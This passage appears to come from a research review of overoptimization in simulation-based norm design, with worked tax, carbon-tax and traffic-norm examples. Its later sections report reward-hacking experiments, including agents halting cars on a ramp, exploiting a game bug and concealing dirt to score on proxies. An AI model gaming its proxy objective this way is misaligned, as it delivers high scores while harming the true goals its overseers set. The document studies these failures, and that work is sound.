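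Their first theorem is that if the optimizer settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective is at its minimum. Otherwise the optimizer could lower one of these attributes a little further, use the freed resources to raise an included one, and improve its objective.

The second theorem gives the conditions under which an attribute at its floor is a disaster. For any level of overall utility, however low, complete optimization will push utility down to that level or below if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete objective if and only if, for each utility level, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns to every attribute are one way to meet this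 condition.

A small invented example shows how much depends on the floor. Let $x$ be equality and $y$ be privacy, in arbitrary units that can be negative. Tax inspections convert privacy into equality one for one, so $x+y\le 0$, and overall utility is

$$U(x,y)=-e^{-x}-e^{-y}$$

The society starts at $x=-1$ and $y=1$, with a utility of about −3.1. A search that maximizes equality alone first raises utility, which peaks at −2 when both are zero. After that, the loss of privacy outweighs each further gain in equality. If privacy can't fall below −1, utility ends at its starting value of about −3.1. If privacy can fall to −3, utility ends at about −20.

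The second theorem doesn't fully apply to a scale that stops at −1, because outcomes on that scale can't be arbitrarily bad. The harm from an omission then depends on how bad an outcome at −1 is. The theorems also assume that the optimizer can trade any attribute for any other and always reaches the highest value of its objective. An optimizer that sets the twelve numbers in a tax code can make only some of these trades. It may be unable to affect privacy at all, in which case leaving privacy out of its objective does no harm.

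The theorem applies to every objective that leaves out at least one attribute, so it still applies when a second value is added, as Montes and Sierra did when they combined equality with fairness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to avoid the harm. In the first, the optimizer keeps all omitted attributes at their starting levels. If the objective values the included attributes correctly at those levels, every gain in the objective is then a gain in utility. In the second, the designer revises the objective often enough to keep up with what people currently care about most. This works as long as the optimizer moves slowly and doesn't waste resources.

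### When people respond to the norm

Even with a perfect measure of the value, a search can also fail if the simulator assumes people will behave under a new norm as they did under the old one. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument about economic models in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Economists at the time fitted equations to past data, such as how much of their income households spent, and used them to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that these equations describe choices people made while expecting the old policy to continue. A new policy changes which choices are sensible, so it also changes the equations.

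For example, households may save most of a tax cut that they expect to last a year and spend most of one that they expect to be permanent. An equation fitted to temporary cuts would then underestimate the spending that follows a permanent cut. Under a stable policy, the equation could forecast well for decades without revealing the problem. To avoid this problem, Lucas favored modelling what stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the technology available to them, and deriving behaviour from that.

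The following example has a single tax and no noise. The tax rate is $t$, and the tax base is the amount of income people earn and declare, set to 1 when there is no tax. People earn and declare less as the rate rises, so the true base is $(1-t)^{0.5}$ and the true revenue is

$$R(t)=t\,(1-t)^{0.5}$$

The current rate is 0.3. The designer observes a base of $0.7^{0.5}\approx 0.837$ and builds a simulator that fixes the base at that size, so the predicted revenue is $0.837\,t$. Both formulas give 0.251 at the current rate, so the designer could not distinguish them with any amount of data collected at that rate.

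The predicted revenue rises with every increase in the rate, so the search returns $t=1$, with a predicted revenue of 0.837. The actual revenue at that rate is zero, because nobody declares any income. Setting the derivative of $R$ to zero gives $2(1-t)=t$, so the true optimum is $t=2/3$, where revenue is 0.385.

If the designer caps the rate, the search always returns the cap. Raising the cap therefore shows what happens as the search gets wider:

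| Highest rate allowed | Predicted revenue | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.251 | 0.251 |
| 0.50 | 0.418 | 0.354 |
| 0.67 | 0.558 | 0.385 |
| 0.80 | 0.669 | 0.358 |
| 0.90 | 0.753 | 0.285 |
| 1.00 | 0.837 | 0 |

The wrong simulator produces good recommendations over a wide range of caps on the tax rate. With a cap of 0.5, it recommends the best rate allowed, although it overstates the revenue. Its recommendation doesn't become worse than the current rate until the cap passes about 0.93. Past the true optimum, predicted revenue keeps rising while actual revenue falls, which is overoptimization. The error is largest at the rate where the tax performs worst, so the error and the true value are far from independent.

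A small change in the rate would have given some warning. At a rate of 0.35, the simulator predicts revenue of 0.293 and the actual revenue is 0.282, about 4% less, but noise in real tax data could easily hide a difference of that size.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a more complicated example of a wrong behavioural assumption. An algorithm recommends content to a user for 100 rounds, and the user's taste drifts toward whatever they have already consumed. The designer knows the user's original taste but underestimates the drift, setting a parameter that resists it to 50 when its true value is 5. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the designer's score and the user's true satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8. But the top-scoring version, with a score of 61,099, has a true satisfaction of only 986, about 2% of the 56,539 that the best available version reaches.

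The size of that loss depends heavily on how El-Mhamdi and Hoang define satisfaction. It rises sharply when the recommendation is within a few thousandths of the user's current taste and is tiny otherwise, so a slight error in predicting that taste ruins the result. The example shows that the winning candidate can be terrible even when the correlation across all candidates is 0.8, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang say it is not compelling evidence about practice.

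Machine-learning researchers call the same problem performativity, where a deployed model changes the behaviour it was trained to predict. Maier, Maier and David (2025) point out in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the function being optimized then changes as the optimizer searches. This is usual for norms, since a fine is meant to change behaviour.

### Should a designer expect overoptimization?

Maier and colleagues call the strong case a "plausible default". They write about general-purpose AI, but their argument would cover any optimizer with an incomplete objective. Nobody can write down the true goal in full, so nobody can measure how the error is distributed. Avoiding harm requires the error to have a thinner tail than the true value, and they consider that unlikely when the objective leaves so many things unconstrained. Since nobody can locate in advance the point where optimization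 becomes harmful, they argue that developers need to limit optimization.

The step from "we can't rule it out" to "we should expect it" is weak. The theorems behind it cover particular families of distributions and don't establish how often each family occurs. Comparing tails also isn't the right test for the bounded scores common in norm design.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion without heavy tails. In their model, the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and a highly capable agent that knows how the world works maximizes a proxy for it. They assume that the number of possible outcomes is vast, that the true reward of one outcome gives no information about that of any other, and that the agent can rarely count on reaching any particular outcome. They also assume that almost all outcomes are nearly worthless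 compared with the present state of the world. Under these assumptions, a proxy that contains little information about the true reward will lead the agent to one of the worthless outcomes. An agent acting at random is safe because it lacks the skill to bring about anything so unusual.

Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward:

$$\text{information}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\,D(v\,\|\,q)$$

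Here $p$ is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome, $v$ is the threshold for safe performance, and $q$ is roughly the reward from optimizing an arbitrary objective. $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probabilities are. With $v=0.5$, $q=0.01$ and $p$ equal to one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, which would fit in a 300-kilobyte file. Marklund and colleagues have far larger numbers in mind, perhaps terabytes for each of millions of outcomes. But $D$ grows only with the logarithm of $1/q$, so reaching terabytes by lowering $q$ would require an extraordinarily small value. The size of the barrier depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

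The model is also a poor fit for a tax code with twelve numbers. Changing one rate from 0.30 to 0.31 usually changes the outcome only slightly, so a designer who knows the value of one tax code knows a lot about the value of similar codes. Marklund and colleagues prove a second theorem for this case, in which outcomes form groups with equal rewards and only the groups are independent. If a capable agent could reach one of the groups half the time, the minimum in the example above drops to about 5 bits. The original result is more worrying for norms written in ordinary language, where the space of possible rules is enormous and small changes in wording can have large effects.

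Even in their model, some optimization is good. They prove that for any amount of information there is a proxy with which a sufficiently restrained agent improves on the starting point, provided that some of the default options really are better than others. They call this Goldilocks' Law.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, get a much milder result from a similar model. Their true rewards are also independent across outcomes, but they follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The designer learns about them from $M$ comparisons between pairs of outcomes. When every outcome is available, the gain over the default satisfies

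$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2M)\}}$$

where $K$ measures optimization pressure. Choosing the best of 50,000 candidates corresponds to a $K$ of about 9.8, which would allow a gain of up to 4.4 standard deviations. With only 1,000 comparisons, the limit is 3.9. So limited information puts a ceiling on what the search can gain, but the ceiling itself doesn't imply a collapse.

Both models assume that outcomes are independent, so that assumption can't explain their disagreement. They differ on the value of an outcome the designer knows nothing about. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, such an outcome is on average as good as the default, so ending up with one by mistake does no harm on average. Marklund and colleagues assume that such an outcome is nearly worthless and that the default is much better.

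The other results divide in a similar way, by where the large errors are. If errors are independent of true value, a better norm system always has at least as good a chance of passing any threshold as a worse one. The selected norm systems then can't be worse on average than a random draw from the search space, even with heavy tails. For selection to do worse than that, the largest overstatements have to be of bad norm systems, as in Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong case, the privacy example and the tax example. A random draw, though, may be much worse than the current law, which has usually survived years of complaints and amendments.

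When the search covers extreme norms and the simulated people don't adapt, there is good reason to expect the simulator to be wrong about the bad norms. Extreme norms provoke the strongest reactions, and a simulator fitted to moderate norms leaves those reactions out. A search limited to rates close to ones that societies have tried is much less prone to these errors, as the upper rows of the tax table show.

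A designer who takes this uncertainty into account can do better without knowing the truth. Aouad and colleagues use a proxy equal to the expected true reward given the data, and prove that the chosen outcome then has the same expected proxy reward and expected true reward. With such a proxy, a wider search can't lower the expected true reward. In the tax example, a designer who gives a fixed base and the responsive one equal probability maximizes expected revenue at a rate of about 0.87. If the responsive base is the real one, revenue is 0.315, which is better than the 0.251 at the current rate. But a designer who gives the responsive base a probability of only 1% chooses a rate above 0.999, and the actual revenue is about 0.006.

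## What published optimal norms do inside their own models

When a paper includes both its winning norms and the simulation's rules, a reader can often work out which feature of the model produces the high score. Such an analysis can show how a search goes wrong, but not how often this happens.

### The winning tax codes

Montes and Sierra ran four searches on the tax society described earlier. One maximized equality, one fairness, and one the combined grade. The fourth looked for the code that maximized the lower of its equality and fairness scores. The rates and shares below are listed from the poorest group to the richest.

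| Search target | Tax rates (%) | Shares of the fund (%) | Catch rate | Fine | Equality | Fairness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 44% | 61% | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| Fairness | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 45% | 56% | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Combined grade | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 31% | 77% | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
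| Worse of the two | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 | 45% | 85% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

Agents pay at every step, so even the mild-looking equality code takes about a quarter of everyone's wealth ten times. Montes and Sierra interpret its moderate numbers as a compromise in which the code moves enough money to narrow the distribution, but not so much that rich and poor swap places.

The equality code has the lowest fairness score of the four, −0.28, which means that about 36% of the evaders finish in the poorest fifth. In the sample run that Montes and Sierra plot, most of the evaders become the richest agents, because an evader who escapes keeps all its wealth and still collects a share of the fund. The fairness score does not depend on how rich those evaders are, and it is still higher than the −0.59 for doing nothing.

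The fairness code relies on taxes and redistribution rather than unusually harsh enforcement. Its catch rate is almost the same as the equality code's, and its fine is lower. It takes 72% and 66% from the two richest groups, where uncaught evaders tend to be, and gives 42% of the fund to the middle group, which consists mostly of agents who pay their taxes. The poorest group pays 1% and gets 2% of the fund, so evaders who fall into it have almost no way to recover. But that group has 40 members and the society has only ten evaders, so at least 30 of the agents stuck there have paid everything they owed. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that the code impoverishes many law-abiding agents.

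They find the combined code the hardest to interpret. Its highest tax rate, 79%, falls on the second-poorest group.

The last code in the table has the highest fine, 85%, but scores only 0.74 on fairness. The combined code scores 0.88 with a fine of 77%, and the fairness code scores 0.93 with a fine of 56%. The codes differ in their other numbers too, so this doesn't prove that a higher fine reduces fairness, but it fits Montes and Sierra's view that the codes punish evaders largely by moving money elsewhere. The code with the 85% fine also splits the society into two clusters, one above 50 units of wealth and one below, with all the evaders in the poorer cluster. Many people would hesitate to call such a society equal, but its equality score is still 0.74 because the Gini index can be fairly low when each cluster is narrow and the gap between them is moderate.

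### Why the equality code doesn't take everything

The simulated agents can't respond to a high tax by working less or hiding their savings, so moderate rates must score well for some other reason. Montes and Sierra don't derive that reason, but their rules are simple enough to work it out by hand. The calculations in this part are this report's own.

Suppose that nobody evades, everyone pays the same rate $c$, and all agents get equal shares of the fund. If the average wealth is $\bar x$, an agent with wealth $x$ has

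$$x' = (1-c)\,x + 1.05\,c\,\bar x$$

after one step. The second term is the same for everyone, so it cancels when we subtract one agent's wealth from another's. Each gap therefore shrinks by a factor of $1-c$, while average wealth grows by a factor of $1+0.05c$. The Gini index starts at about one third and changes by the ratio of these two factors at every step, so after ten steps it is

$$GI_{10}=\frac13\left(\frac{1-c}{1+0.05c}\right)^{10}$$

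The equality score, $1-2\,GI_{10}$, is 0.78 at a rate of 10%, 0.94 at 20% and about 0.975 at 27%, which is the average rate in the published equality code. It reaches 0.9995 at 50% and exactly 1 at 100%. Every increase in the rate raises the score, so the optimal rate is 100%, which confiscates everything.

The ten evaders make a 100% tax less equal. Under this tax, a law-abiding agent owns only its latest share of the fund. An evader who escapes also keeps its earlier shares, so after three escapes in a row it owns nearly four times as much as a taxpayer. With ten evaders and the published catch rate of 44%, the equality score of a 100% tax falls to about 0.89. Raising the catch rate to its cap of 50% increases the score to only 0.91, below the published 0.95. At lower tax rates, taxpayers keep some of their savings, so a successful evader gets less far ahead of them.

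Moderate rates score best in this model because of the evaders. The number of evaders is an arbitrary choice, but it has a large effect. With one evader instead of ten, the 100% tax scores about 0.99, which is more than a 27% flat rate scores even when nobody evades. The model contains no incentives to work or save, so rates of 20% to 35% don't reflect a balance between equality and incentives, though a policy-maker might read them that way.

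The exact rates mean even less. Because of the 0.9 stopping rule, the published code is only a good one that the search happened to find, and there may be better ones with quite different rates.

### How much the diagnostic tools reveal

Montes and Sierra, who call the model a toy, recommend that designers examine a winning norm system before accepting it, and they provide two tools for this. A designer who finds something unacceptable with either tool is supposed to change the norms or the grading functions and search again.

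One tool is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide credit for a team's result among its members, here the four norms. To remove a norm, Montes and Sierra replace its numbers with those of the do-nothing code. They measure how much the alignment score rises when they put the norm back, and average this over all combinations of the other norms. The four Shapley values should add up to the total improvement over the do-nothing code.

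| Norm | In the equality code | In the fairness code | In the combined code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Redistribution shares | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Catch rate | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

The tool is useful for fairness. It assigns about as much credit to the redistribution shares as to the catch rate or the fine, so the designer can see that this code punishes evaders partly through a rule that affects everyone.

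Almost all of the improvement in equality comes from redistribution, although the tax rates get most of the credit and redistribution gets almost none. Montes and Sierra take this division of credit as support for their idea that the wealth distribution shrinks right after tax collection. But a tax that takes the same fraction from everyone leaves the Gini index unchanged, and the rates in the equality code are close to flat. Using the average starting wealth of each group, the Gini index between groups is 0.320 before the first collection, 0.315 after it, and 0.208 once the fund is paid out.

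The redistribution norm has a Shapley value of only 0.03 because the do-nothing code already divides the fund equally. The value measures only how much the published shares improve on equal shares. A designer who concluded that the sharing rule hardly matters might give the whole fund to the richest group, which would make inequality much worse.

Evaders keep a 100% tax from being optimal in this code, but the low Shapley values for the catch rate and the fine could similarly mislead readers into thinking that evasion has little to do with equality. Shapley values compare versions of the norms within one fixed society, so they can't show how the optimum would change with a different number of evaders.

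A norm with a Shapley value of zero can still affect the score. Montes and Sierra prove that such a norm has no effect if adding any norm never lowers the score, but they found that this condition holds for the equality code and not for the other two. The tax rates in the combined code may therefore help in some combinations of norms and hurt in others.

The other tool is the compatibility score, which is a norm system's lowest score on any of the designer's values. For the equality code it is −0.28, a clear sign that the code neglects fairness. This is probably the more useful of the two tools, because the designer only has to check the winning norm system against every value they have defined.

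It can't warn about a value the designer hasn't defined, such as freedom to save or a reason to work. It would flag a 100% tax in the society with ten evaders, where the fairness score would be about −0.8 if the simulator breaks ties in wealth at random. But it would do so because evaders got ahead of everyone else, not because people had lost all their savings. Both tools examine a norm system inside the simulator, so neither can detect a reaction the simulator leaves out.

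### Winners that break the stated limits

Riad and colleagues used the same tax society to search for codes that serve several values at once. In their larger problem, the government wants equality. The richest group wants a large share of total wealth, the second-richest wants to gain as much as possible from the fund, the middle group wants fairness, and the poorest wants a low tax rate. The second-poorest group has no value of its own. An evolutionary algorithm produces a set of codes that make different trade-offs, and 200 simulated citizens vote for one of them.

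The paper repeats Montes and Sierra's limits, which are that the catch rate can't exceed 50% and the redistribution shares must add up to 100%. The winning codes break both limits. For the two-value problem, the paper lists one code with a catch rate of 91.72% and shares that add up to 276%, and another with a catch rate of 99.88% and shares that add up to 269%. The winning code for five values has a catch rate of 96.05% and shares that add up to 372%. Taken literally, that code pays out almost four times as much money as the fund contains.

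The program may convert these numbers before using them. Halving the catch rates and dividing each share by the total would satisfy both limits, but the paper doesn't mention doing this. Whether it did affects its claim to have improved on Montes and Sierra. One of the two-value codes scores 0.86 on equality and 0.80 on fairness, but if the authorities really catch evaders 92% of the time, that code solves an easier problem than the one Montes and Sierra set.

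The voting rule is also strange. Each citizen picks a number in the tax code at random and votes for the code where that number is highest. As written, this means a citizen that picks its own tax rate votes to pay as much as possible. This may be why the elected code for five values takes 70.54% from the poorest group at each step, the highest rate of any group, even though the poorest group wanted only low taxes.

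The first version of the paper by Riad and colleagues reports a fairness score of 7, although its fairness formula, borrowed from Montes and Sierra, can't exceed 1 when it uses the proportion of evaders in the poorest group. The paper also reports an equality score of 0.99999582. By the formula above, a flat tax of about 69% could achieve that score if nobody evaded, but the score is practically impossible if evaders escape half the time. The number of evaders was random in each iteration, and Riad and colleagues averaged over many runs only after the search had finished, so one possible explanation is that the search rewarded a code for a lucky run with no evaders.

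The assumptions about people are as rigid as in the original model. Evaders never reconsider, and each group's values are fixed in advance and known to the government. Most of the evaluation tests the search algorithms rather than the norms. It runs four algorithms 30 times each and compares how good a set of trade-offs each one finds. Riad and colleagues did not try any of the winning codes outside the model.

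### A carbon tax with fixed expectations

The tax society is not meant to be realistic, so its oddities may not carry over to simulators built on real data. In *Optimizing carbon tax for decentralized electricity markets using an agent-based model*, Kell, McGough and Forshaw (2020) searched for a British carbon tax for the years 2018 to 2035. Their simulator, ElecSim, starts with the power plants and companies that existed in 2018. The companies are agents that invest in plants and sell electricity.

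The search aimed for a low average electricity price and low carbon emissions per unit of electricity in 2035. In one version, a genetic algorithm chose a separate tax level for each of 18 years, between £0 and £250 per tonne of carbon dioxide. In the other, it chose a tax that followed a straight line, which could rise or fall over time. Both versions converged on carbon-free electricity at less than £10 per megawatt-hour. The best taxes were at least £81 per tonne in every year and averaged £240.

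Carbon-free electricity at such a low price would be a remarkable success, and the result depends heavily on how the companies form expectations. A company in the model decides whether to build a plant by estimating the plant's income ten years ahead. It updates its forecast of the carbon tax from past data, but takes future electricity prices from a reference scenario published by the British government. So when a carbon tax leads to heavy solar construction and the price of electricity collapses, companies keep investing as if they could sell power at the reference price.

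Real investors would try to anticipate the collapse. Plants in the model offer their electricity at running cost, which is very low for solar, and a price near that level leaves little to repay construction. A company that expected £5 per megawatt-hour might never build the solar farm. Lucas's objection applies again, because companies in the model form their price expectations as if the new policy did not exist. The model also holds demand fixed, so nobody uses more electricity when it becomes almost free.

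A high carbon tax may still cut emissions. The prediction that it would also make electricity nearly free is much more doubtful, because it depends on companies continuing to build plants that would earn far less than they expect.

Kell and colleagues selected three of the winning taxes (the highest, the lowest and a flat one) and used 80 further runs to see how much the results varied. With all three, solar provided about 60% of electricity by 2035. The highest tax led to more nuclear power, and the lowest to more gas between 2026 and 2031. But the companies form their expectations the same way in all the runs. The comparison also doesn't include a future without a carbon tax, so it is hard to tell how much of the solar growth the tax caused.

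Kell and colleagues had earlier checked ElecSim by starting it in 2013 and comparing its projections with the real electricity mix of 2018. The tax society was checked less against reality, but ElecSim's check still can't show how companies would respond to the much larger changes the search recommends. Kell and colleagues list a sensitivity analysis and a model of uncertain reactions by consumers and companies as future work.

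### Norms that agents have a reason to follow

One way to deal with people's reactions is to accept only norms that agents would choose to follow. In *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (2017), Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues tried this with simulated cars at a road junction. The cars move on a 7-by-7 grid, and each sees only the four cells around its front.

The cars start with no traffic rules. When cars collide, the program records the situation and creates possible norms for it, such as giving way to the right, giving way to the left, always giving way or never giving way. It distributes these among the cars and tracks how well each norm works. A car gets a reward of 0 for colliding, 0.7 for stopping safely and 1 for moving forward safely. Norms with above-average rewards spread to more cars, and the process ends when the share of cars using each norm stops changing.

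The aim is an evolutionarily stable norm system, which means that once every car follows it, no car can do better by switching to another. In 1,000 simulations, the cars took an average of 54 rounds to settle on their norms. Where one of two cars had to stop, they settled on giving way to the right 49% of the time and to the left 51%. This result makes sense for real traffic too, because either convention works as long as everybody uses the same one.

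Morales and colleagues then tested whether the winning norm system would last. In each of 100 simulations, all cars started with that system, and the program kept introducing cars with random alternatives. One simulation created 2,500 alternative norm systems in its first 200 rounds. The share of cars using the original system sometimes fell for a few rounds, but every car was using it by the end of every simulation.

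This test is more demanding than any in the tax studies, because the norms have to survive among agents who could gain by abandoning them. But the rival norms come from the same simulator and can only allow or forbid moving forward in a given situation. The simulated cars also always obey their current norm. Real drivers can edge into the junction or misjudge a gap, and the test doesn't show whether the norms would survive that.

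Another of their experiments shows how ranking norms by a reasonable measure can lead to an absurd choice. They varied the reward for stopping safely from 0 to 1 to represent cars with more or less fear of collisions. At 0, the cars never gave way and avoided no collisions. At 0.7 and 0.8, they avoided up to 93%. At 1, stopping was worth as much as moving, so the cars adopted norms that made them stop for each other indefinitely, and avoided all collisions. Anyone who ranked these norm systems by collisions avoided would pick the one that leaves cars stuck at the junction, although the stated task was to reach their destinations quickly without crashing.

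Requiring compliance to be rational also limits what the method can be used for. Morales and colleagues point out that it can't produce norms for a goal that the agents don't share. The car agents avoid collisions only because they prefer not to collide. By contrast, the method couldn't produce a norm for paying taxes, because each agent would rather keep its money. The researchers planned to add sanctions to make following such norms worthwhile, but the designer would then have to model how people respond to sanctions.

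### From one simulation to another

More recent work still focuses on better search methods and richer simulations. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews methods for creating and revising norms, and discusses how concise the norms are, what they can express and how hard they are to find. It covers a result that finding even one conditional norm that correctly separates good behaviour from bad is NP-complete, so no efficient method for all cases is known. Such results help a designer find a norm that fits the specification, but they don't address whether the specification matches a real society.

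*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) recommends that researchers first use simple mathematical models to generate hypotheses and find where the risks concentrate, then run expensive simulations with language-model agents in those areas to make the results more realistic. This could expose some artifacts of the simple models, because an artifact of one simulator may not exist in another. But the second stage is still a simulation, and language-model agents may misrepresent people in some of the same ways as the simple models.

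None of the norm searches described here tested the norms it selected on people, and no one appears to have published such a test for any norm system from this line of research. Other researchers have used simulations to design rules for sharing money and then tested those rules on people in laboratories.

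## Experiments in which the true objective is known

Without a test on people, nobody knows the true value of a published tax code or how far its score overstates that value. Some researchers avoid this problem by choosing the true objective themselves. They compute it in every run but give the search only a proxy. Then they increase the optimization pressure in steps and record both values, so they can measure any overoptimization directly.

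*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) gives a simple example in which a simulated robot cleans up dirt on a grid. Before any training, the experimenters compared two hand-written behaviours on 20 random layouts. A robot that took the dirt to a bin scored 23.9 on the proxy and 3.6 on the true objective, while one that just concealed the dirt it stood on scored 24.0 and 0. Selecting behaviours by proxy score alone would therefore not favour taking the dirt to the bin.

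Experiments in which the true objective is known are good at showing how a proxy fails and how the failure depends on optimization pressure. They are weaker evidence of how often proxies fail, because the experimenter chooses the proxy. They also tend to leave out the gap between simulation and reality, since the same simulator usually produces both the proxy score and the true score.

### Nine proxies in four simulators

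Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic experiment of this kind. They trained neural networks by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually favors those that earn more reward. The networks acted in four simulators:

- Traffic: the network controls the acceleration of a few automated cars among simulated human drivers. The true objective is short commutes with little speeding up and slowing down.
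- COVID: each day the network tightens, loosens or keeps the social-distancing rules, which have five levels, in a simulated population based on data from Austin, Texas. The true objective balances health, economic and political costs.
- Blood sugar: every five minutes the network decides how much insulin to give a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.
- Riverraid: the network flies a plane in an Atari game and shoots at enemies.

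Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxies for these tasks. Some give the right considerations the wrong weights, some replace one quantity with another that seems to mean the same thing, and one measures the right quantity in only part of the road network. They increased the optimization pressure mainly by making the neural networks a hundred to ten thousand times larger.

| Simulator | Proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
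|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
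| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Blood sugar | Health risk instead of treatment cost | Yes | No |

The clearest failure occurred when average speed was the proxy. Cars on a ramp had to merge onto a busy highway, which slowed the cars already there. Small networks learned to merge with little disturbance. Above a certain size, the networks stopped the automated cars on the ramp and left them there. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake to let a few others in, but the average commute got much longer because the passengers on the ramp never arrived. The results from the smaller networks gave little warning of this change.

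The COVID case is closest to norm design. When the proxy left out political cost, larger networks imposed strict rules earlier, before intensive-care wards began to fill. This kept intensive-care use and the average strictness of the rules low. Pan and colleagues count it as a failure because strict rules without visible signs of an epidemic may cause unrest. But many people would welcome that policy, and whether it is worse depends on how much weight the true objective gives to political cost.

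The insulin case has the same difficulty. Larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At 32 cents a unit for insulin and 1,350 dollars for an emergency visit, the safer treatment cost more overall. A patient who needs the cheapest treatment would consider this a failure, but one who can pay more might consider it a success. So whether two of the five failures count as failures depends on whose values are treated as the true ones, even though the experimenters could compute everything exactly.

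In Riverraid, the proxy with the shooting penalty rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Some of the networks exploited a simulator bug that halts the plane at the start of the level while the game keeps running, so the plane can survive for a long time without shooting. The proxy still did no harm overall, because larger networks usually flew better, survived longer and collected points at checkpoints along the river.

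Four of the nine proxies were harmless as the networks grew, but one of them looks worse with longer training. When Pan and colleagues put too little weight on smooth movement in Riverraid, the true reward rose with the proxy at first and then fell as training continued. In the traffic simulator, finer control over acceleration left the proxy about the same while the true reward dropped, so a designer watching only the proxy would have missed the drop.

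Checking the correlation between proxy and true reward beforehand wouldn't have caught most of these failures. The correlation was negative only for the proxy that replaced commute time with average speed. It was positive in the other failures, which fits the theoretical warning that a good overall correlation is weak evidence about the top scorers.

### Random proxies in small problems

Pan and colleagues designed their proxies to be wrong, so we shouldn't expect their failure rate of five out of nine elsewhere. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) instead drew rewards at random. They generated small decision problems, such as finding a way across a grid or down a branching tree. For each problem, they drew a true reward and an unrelated one, then blended the two in different proportions to make proxies closer to or further from the true reward.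 The problems were small enough to solve without neural networks. Optimization pressure was a setting that controlled how strictly the solution favored the best actions over random ones.

As optimization increased, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. In most of the others, more optimization did no damage. The drop can occur even in a problem with only two states and two actions, so it doesn't require a clever optimizer or a complicated environment.

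Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop geometrically. A solution determines how often the agent takes each action in each state, and the possible combinations of these frequencies form a solid with flat faces. The search first moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which usually raises the true reward too. When it reaches a face, it can't go further in that direction, so it moves along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

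An invented example shows how optimizing a proxy can first raise the true objective and then lower it. Suppose the proxy is $x+y$ and the true objective is $2y-x$, where $y$ can't exceed 1 and $x$ can't exceed 3. Starting from zero, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to raise both numbers equally. When both reach 1, the proxy is 2 and the true objective has risen from 0 to 1. After that, only $x$ can grow, and when it reaches 3, the proxy has risen to 4 but the true objective has fallen to −1. Any limit on a tax rate or a fine could cause the same kind of reversal.

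The 19.3% figure depends on the mix of problems and on how close the proxies were to the true objective. A designer's proxy is thought out rather than randomly blended, but its errors aren't random either.

### Reward models and the curve of overoptimization

Experiments on language models provided the first detailed measurements of how the true objective changes with optimization pressure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the true objective in place of human judges. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters to predict its choices. Because these proxies were fitted to limited data, their errors resemble those of a fitted simulator more than those of a badly chosen formula.

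They then optimized a language model from the GPT-3 series against each proxy in two ways. One was best-of-$n$ selection, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself.

To measure optimization pressure, they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimized model's answers and the original model's answers. For best-of-$n$ it is simply $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, two formulas described the gain in the gold score:

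$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes how quickly the true score improves at first, and $\beta$ how strongly overoptimization lowers it. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the true score peaks when picking from about 150 answers and loses all its gains when picking from 24 million. Best-of-$n$ therefore overoptimizes slowly as $n$ grows. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

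Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so the true score peaked higher and later. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization but overoptimized about as much as a smaller one. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect on the true score as stopping early.

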